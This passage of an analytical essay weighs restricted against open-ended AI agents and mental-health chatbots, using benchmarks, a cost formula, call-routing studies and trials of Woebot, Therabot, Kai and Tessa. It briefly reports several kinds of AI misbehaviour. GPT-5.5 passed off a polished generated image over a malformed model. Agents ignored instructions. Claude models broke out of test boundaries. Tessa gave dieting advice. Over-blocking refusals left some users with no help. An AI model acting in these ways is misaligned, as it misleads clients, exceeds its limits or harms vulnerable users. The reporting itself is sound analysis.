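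Some of that rise comes from a better setup for the agents. For its update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This small piece of fixed structure improved the results. It controls when the work is good enough to hand over but leaves the first agent free to choose how to do it.

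A system restricted to a list of tasks could attempt hardly any of these projects. Someone would have to write a flow for each one, and writing a flow for a one-off job could easily take longer than doing the job. An open-ended agent can now do about two-fifths of the projects.

The index doesn't measure harm, though. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people accepted only 6.3%, so a client who relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of bad work.

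### When restriction pays

An airline can combine these costs with the benefit of fewer harms in a simple calculation. Suppose the open-ended agent serves a share c₁ of requests and causes serious harm on a share q₁. The restricted agent's shares are c₂ and q₂. Each served request is worth v, and each harm costs L on average. The expected value per request is:

Open-ended: c₁v − q₁L

Restricted: c₂v − q₂L

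If the restricted agent causes harm less often, it is worth more when:

L > (c₁ − c₂)v / (q₁ − q₂)

As an illustration, suppose the open-ended agent serves 90% of requests and the restricted one 70%, their harm rates are 0.5% and 0.05%, and a served request is worth $5. Restriction then gives up $1 per request and prevents 0.0045 harms, so it pays when the average harm costs more than about $222. All of these numbers are invented, and changing one at a time moves the threshold a long way:

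| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | $222 |
| The restricted agent serves 85% of requests | $56 |
| Staff handle the unserved requests at $3 each | $133 |
| Restriction adds 50 cents per request in labour and computation | $333 |
| The open-ended agent's harm rate is 1% | $105 |
| The open-ended agent's harm rate is 0.1% | $2,000 |

The difference between the harm rates is the hardest input to estimate. An airline can count the requests it serves and look up what a booking earns, but by the 3/n rule it would need about 6,000 test conversations with no harm to show that the restricted agent's harm rate is below 0.05%. Published violation rates can't replace these tests because they don't measure harm. The average loss is also hard to estimate if most of it comes from a few disasters.

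The restriction must also prevent the harm used to justify it. A gate on tool calls would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from making its false promise, so losses from such promises do not justify the gate.

The result of the rule also depends on who applies it. An airline deciding in its own interest counts only the losses it bears. If customers bear most of the loss and few complain, the airline may prefer the open-ended agent even where restriction would be better for everyone taken together. Competition from rivals that ignore customers' losses pushes it further toward that choice.

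### Bounded services and the pull towards agents

Two older arguments about advanced AI reach different conclusions about where this pressure leads. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that AI can become very capable without being a general agent that pursues its own long-term goals. Developers can build many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. They can meet new demands by combining services or building more, and can automate the building too.

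Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that it would be hard to stop at tools, which only inform people and leave them to decide and act. People are slow, so a business that lets its system act directly will outcompete one that waits for human approval. Agents should also become better at thinking, because a system that can choose its actions can choose which data to look at, which software to use and how long to work on a problem.

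Software repair fits the second part of Gwern's argument well, because the agents in Dai and colleagues' tests did better by being able to run code, read the result and decide what to try next. The first part also looks stronger now. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work for days on ambiguous engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and nobody could approve every step of that work without losing most of the speed.

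But these results damage Drexler's argument less than they seem to, because the repair agents' success is evidence against scripting an agent's steps but little evidence against limiting its task. A repair agent in Vals AI's tests chooses its own steps, but its task and resources are bounded: it works on one issue in one container and delivers one patch. Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes on average.

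The disagreement is then whether those limits will last as agents take on longer jobs. A job that runs for days across several code repositories has a much looser boundary than a single patch. The boundary can also fail, as it did when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. I would put more weight on Gwern's prediction for the steps an agent takes, but I regard it as undecided whether the limits on its surroundings will last.

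Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, took a position between the two. It advised developers to start with the simplest design that works, and to accept an agent's higher cost and risk of compounding errors only when the task needs the flexibility. Two of its reasons, cost and accuracy, were good reasons to repair software with a workflow in 2024, but they no longer are now that an agent can fix 96.4% of the issues for 10 cents each. Predictability, another of its reasons, is still a good one, given how often unguarded agents broke the airline's rules in He and colleagues' tests.

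### What firms have chosen

Salesforce has moved towards more structure in Agentforce, its product for building sales and customer service agents. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) describes a new version with a programming language, Agent Script, intended to make the agents more predictable. A company can write some steps as fixed rules and leave others to the language model.

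Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, presented this as a loss of confidence. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also drifted off their task when users asked distracting questions. Salesforce called the story an oversimplification, according to Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

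Salesforce's own publications support much of the story. *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes an agent that Salesforce built to quiz thousands of its salespeople on new products, and that drifted from its purpose as they used it. *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* reports that the agents in Salesforce's first deployments sometimes misbehaved despite detailed prompts. In its introduction to the language, the company now advises customers to use ordinary code for routing, validation and permissions, which also saves tokens, and to keep the model for tasks that involve ambiguity or judgement.

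These statements come from a company selling the product, and they don't establish how much the scripts reduce failures. Salesforce promises on its *Agent Script* page that critical workflows will follow exactly the same steps every time. Like the proofs about task flows, that promise covers the order of the steps but not whether the model understood the customer. Restriction also reduces flexibility. Salesforce's chief legal officer told Tech Brew that trying to eliminate hallucinations completely might sacrifice creativity.

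Programmers, by contrast, use agents that let the model choose its steps. The Center for AI Safety ran its tests with two of these, Claude Code and Codex, which it describes as the agents developers use every day. The break-even rule can explain why programming and customer service differ. Programming jobs vary so much that a fixed list would miss many of them, and a bad patch usually has to get past tests and a reviewer before it can do harm. Customer-service requests repeat, so one flow can handle many of them, and a wrong refund takes effect immediately.

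Salesforce's experience also suggests that the rule's illustrative numbers may be wrong to give the open-ended agent the higher coverage. Its product director, Aron Kale, says that a lack of trust and control often confines companies' agents to simple questions and low-stakes work. An open-ended agent that could handle 90% of requests will serve far fewer if the company trusts it only with the easy ones. If scripting the agent makes the company willing to hand over refunds and cancellations, the restricted agent could serve more requests than the open-ended one and cause less harm. Restriction would then be worthwhile however small the loss from each harm.

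## What users gain and lose

A firm can count the requests its agent serves, but that count doesn't show how the service affected users. Most experiments so far have used simulated customers, who can't be harmed. Studies of real people can measure whether they liked a service, whether it solved their problem, and whether it hurt them. These results can differ, because people may enjoy a conversation that doesn't help them or trust advice that is bad for them.

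### Menus and open questions on the telephone

In the early 2000s, a company with an automated phone line could greet callers with a directed prompt, which listed the options, or an open prompt, such as "How may I help you?" Many in the industry believed that open prompts made callers happier and calls shorter. The trade magazine Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* makes this case and adds that callers can't pick the wrong menu option if there is no menu.

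Witt and Williams (2003), in *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems*, tested the belief on live calls to two companies. The first was a consumer electronics firm with a technical support line. The directed prompt asked callers to choose between tech support, repairs, product information and store locations. The open prompt asked "What can I help you with?", paused for 2.5 seconds, and then read out the same options. A caller's first reply counted as routable if it contained enough information to send the call to the right place:

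| Greeting before the prompt | Routable, directed prompt | Routable, open prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A welcome | 47% of 250 calls | 31% of 60 |
| A welcome and a short sound | 54% of 196 | 36% of 53 |
| The same, plus a named assistant and a notice that the service had changed | 67% of 131 | 46% of 44 |

The gap in each row is unlikely to be due to chance. The menu left more callers silent, but far fewer were confused. With the open prompt, between 18% and 36% of callers gave replies such as "Hello?", compared with 2% to 4% with the menu. Others named a product without saying what they wanted done with it.

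The second company was a telecoms firm whose employees called a line about pay and benefits. The menu had no advantage here, as about 71% of first replies were routable with it and 72% to 73% with "what would you like to do?" The employees already had some idea of what the line could do. When a first reply failed, a more specific second prompt helped callers who had started with the open question, but those who had started with the menu did worse on the second try. Witt and Williams therefore suggested that a line like this should open with a question and fall back on a menu.

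Poor speech recognition can't explain these results, because a hidden person recognised the speech in the first study, and a person judged whether the replies were routable in the second. The menu worked better at the electronics firm because callers didn't know what they could ask for. With a real recogniser, a menu would also have had the advantage Pieraccini and Huerta described, since short, expected replies are easier to recognise. Better recognition can remove that advantage, but callers still wouldn't know what they could ask for. People facing an empty chat window have the same problem if they don't know what an agent can do, although a language model can at least explain the options when a customer seems lost.

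A longer report on this work, Williams and Witt's *A Comparison of Dialog Strategies for Call Routing* (2004), adds that callers rarely gave more than one piece of information at a time, whatever the prompt. Most of them would not have used the VoiceXML form's ability to accept several details at once. Callers who didn't know how the service was organised liked the directed design best, even though it didn't produce the shortest calls.

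People don't necessarily like menus in general. *Preference, perception, and task completion of open, menu-based, and directed prompts* (Williams, Shaw and colleagues, 2003) reports a test for a retailer in which one directed design scored highest on both preference and task completion, while another was the least liked. The open design had the lowest completion score.

### Two versions of Woebot

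Routing a call takes one or two exchanges, and a mistake usually delays the caller by a few minutes. A chatbot for people with depression holds many conversations, and a bad reply can seriously harm the user. Developers have built both scripted and generative chatbots for depression, so it is the best setting for comparing the two.

Woebot, which launched in 2017, used scripted replies to lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and challenge unhelpful thoughts. In its first trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, college students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than a group that received only information. The trial did not confirm an expected benefit for anxiety.

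In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 American adults to spend two weeks in late 2023 using either a scripted Woebot or one that used a language model. They excluded anyone with a suicide plan or an attempt in the previous year.

The generative version was itself heavily restricted. Each message went through four steps:

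1. A classifier looked for signs that the user might harm themselves or somebody else. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier checked that the message was on topic, and the app steered the user back if it wasn't.
3. The language model wrote a reply, with instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice.
4. Software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words. A filter from Microsoft also screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content.

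Both versions offered the same few exercises, so the trial compared a script with a language model inside the same structure. It can't show how an open-ended chatbot would have done.

| Measure | Generative (81 people) | Scripted (79 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Average bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that the user agreed the chatbot had understood | 98% | 69% |
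| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The generative version was much better than the scripted one at understanding what users told it, but its users were no more satisfied. Users may not have noticed which version they had. 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, but only 34% of the scripted group did, which suggests that about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version.

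After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found that none broke the rules, but four were undesirable. Three were Spanish replies to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth suggested to a user who had reported only feeling hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No rule forbade that suggestion, and rules on an airline agent's tool calls likewise don't forbid false promises.

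Campellone and colleagues all worked for Woebot Health. Their trial was far too small to detect rare harm. No serious events occurred among 81 people, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The trial also didn't measure whether either version relieved depression or anxiety.

### Whether generated conversation relieves symptoms better

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, has a stronger record on symptoms. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental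 Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional.

But a person monitored every conversation and stepped in if a reply was harmful or had no basis in evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which few apps could afford for every user.

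A larger trial tested Kai, another generative chatbot, on 995 Israeli students with psychological distress. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, concludes that it improved anxiety, depression and well-being. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after 12 weeks, on an anxiety scale that runs to 21, students with Kai scored 2.17 points lower than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on a waiting list. The two differences are almost identical, so group therapy seems to have done no better for anxiety than waiting, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive.

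*Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that the trial found no serious adverse effects. Even if all 995 students had used Kai, this result would only show that the rate of such effects is below about 0.3%. EurekAlert! reports that Kai's software alerts a human support team, on call at all hours, when it detects acute distress. Shoshani is the chief psychologist of the company that makes Kai.

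Neither trial included a scripted chatbot, so neither shows whether generated conversation works better. Two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many trials, allow an indirect comparison. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies of scripted chatbots and six of chatbots built on language models. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 randomised trials. The figures below give the improvement over a control group in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

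| Source | Symptom | Scripted | Language model (Du) or "AI-based" (Gong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Du and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Gong and colleagues | Depression | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Gong and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

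The first pair of rows leans towards language models and the second towards scripts, but none of the differences is statistically significant. In Du and colleagues' analysis, the intervals for language models range from serious harm to a huge benefit. Gong and colleagues' "AI-based" group also represents generative chatbots poorly, because it includes systems that use machine learning only to interpret what the user typed. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

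*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that a chatbot's design may not matter much for symptoms. Its pooled estimate for depression among university students rests on three trials, one of a scripted chatbot, one of a hybrid and one of Kai. The trials found closely similar benefits, averaging 0.41 standard deviations, but three trials are too few to establish that the designs are equivalent.

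A direct comparison would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two chatbots, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1, about what Du and colleagues estimate for depression, takes 1,600 people per group. With 80 per group, as in the Woebot trial, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 or more, and five of the eight benefits in the table above are smaller than that.

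It is similarly hard to tell from small trials whether a chatbot built for therapy works better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or no chatbot. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not significant.

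Gong and colleagues found that users were generally satisfied with these chatbots but complained of repetitive conversations. In the trials that reported usage, people used the chatbot on about 13 of 28 days. A language model could plausibly give people a reason to come back, but in the Woebot trial the scripted version had more sessions.

### A script that somebody else changed

Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot to help prevent eating disorders, to give only prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails". Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa later gave dieting advice.

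In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, upgraded its systems and added a feature that generated new answers to users' questions. The following spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years and promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.

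NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. NEDA said Cass had never told it about the new feature. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract.

Whoever is right, the original guarantee was sound for the program the researchers tested, and it stopped applying when Cass changed the program. An organisation that buys a restricted chatbot needs a way to find out when the restriction has been removed, such as a contract clause that forbids changes without approval and a test it can run itself.

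Maxwell said the advice might sound harmless to most people. A filter like Microsoft's in the Woebot trial, which checks for hateful, sexual or violent text and mentions of self-harm, would probably have let it through. The advice was dangerous because of who was reading it, so a rule against it would have to depend on the audience.

The script may not have been safe either. In October 2022, Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, to replace unhealthy snacks such as chips with healthy ones. Rauws said the reply was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written it. If Rauws is right, somebody could have reviewed the line before it reached a user, but nobody removed it. Ostroff didn't think it mattered to the user whether the reply was prewritten.

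Prewritten answers were easier to fix than generated ones. Cass could delete a prewritten line and no user would see it again, but correcting one generated answer doesn't remove all the others like it. Rauws said that the generative feature produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Maxwell got the diet tips a few months later.

### Two founders who closed their apps

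Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) requirements for permission to market it (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). The company already had this problem before it tried to add generative features. Those features made it worse, because the FDA had offered no guidance on how developers should test products built on language models. Darcy also argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

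*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) also attributes the closure partly to a wider preference for generative systems, but Darcy attributes it mainly to regulation. A predictable script evidently didn't make approval cheap enough. A regulator could in principle read every reply in advance, but would still want to know whether the app made patients better.

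The FDA had good reason to ask for more than Woebot Health's trials had shown. But if the FDA's requirements stop a purpose-built app while general chatbots stay available, some people will turn to a product that nobody tested for treating depression. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people already rely on general language models for mental health support. Woebot Health kept nine people to work on something new that will avoid the FDA altogether.

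Joe Braidwood closed a different therapy app, Yara AI, because he had come to believe it was too dangerous, according to Lazzaro (2025) in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. Darcy, by contrast, had found it too expensive to prove that an app was safe enough.

Closing a service can hurt people too. Kelly and colleagues argue that users may grieve for a chatbot they depended on, and that a therapist would normally prepare a patient for the end of treatment. They distinguish closures by whether they are planned and whether users hear about them in advance. Woebot's closure was planned, and its users could download their conversations first, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Tessa's users had no warning. An update that changes how a chatbot responds could have a similar effect. The evidence for all this is still thin, and Kelly and colleagues present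 it as a hypothesis.

### Who pays for a refusal and who pays for an answer

A developer who keeps a generative chatbot running has to decide how it should respond when a user mentions suicide. Letting it answer freely is risky. The *Meta-Framework* paper cites Moore and colleagues, who found that widely used language models did worse than licensed therapists, responding inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts. The models did worst with delusions.

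Many developers therefore don't let the model handle such conversations. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that bypassed ChatGPT whenever it detected the topic and instead sent a prewritten reply referring users to crisis lines. Another system, Clare R, deliberately over-flagged messages for a person to review. Several others confined the language model to a scripted course of therapy, much as Rasa confines it to a task flow.

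A prewritten reply is probably the right choice for the most dangerous moments, because it can't encourage anyone to hurt themselves unless somebody wrote it badly. But someone who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide may get a phone number and the impression that the subject is off limits. The chatbot's records would show this over-blocking as a success, since the classifier fired and the approved message went out.

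The operator is also much more likely to hear about a bad answer than about a bad refusal. A user can screenshot a harmful reply, and Maxwell's screenshot led NEDA to act within a day. A person who gets a list of helplines and closes the app leaves almost no record. An operator that counts only the harms it hears about will give refusals too little weight when it applies the break-even rule, and will restrict the chatbot too much. It is likely to restrict the chatbot too little when free conversation keeps people using the app and the harm happens later, where the operator can't see it.

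Users bear most of the harm whether a system answers or refuses, but different users are affected in each case. Diet tips are dangerous mainly to people with an eating disorder. Refusals do the most damage to people with nowhere else to go, and Kelly and colleagues expect losing a service to hurt rural and poorer users most for the same reason. A high average satisfaction score can hide the harm to both groups.

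Designers of telephone services let a call end in a transfer to an operator, which helps only if an operator answers. Kai's makers pay for a team that can step in at any hour. NEDA promoted Tessa in the same months that it was closing a helpline used by tens of thousands of people each year. Once Tessa was also offline, NEDA could still offer a screening tool and a map of other resources, but users could not talk to either one.
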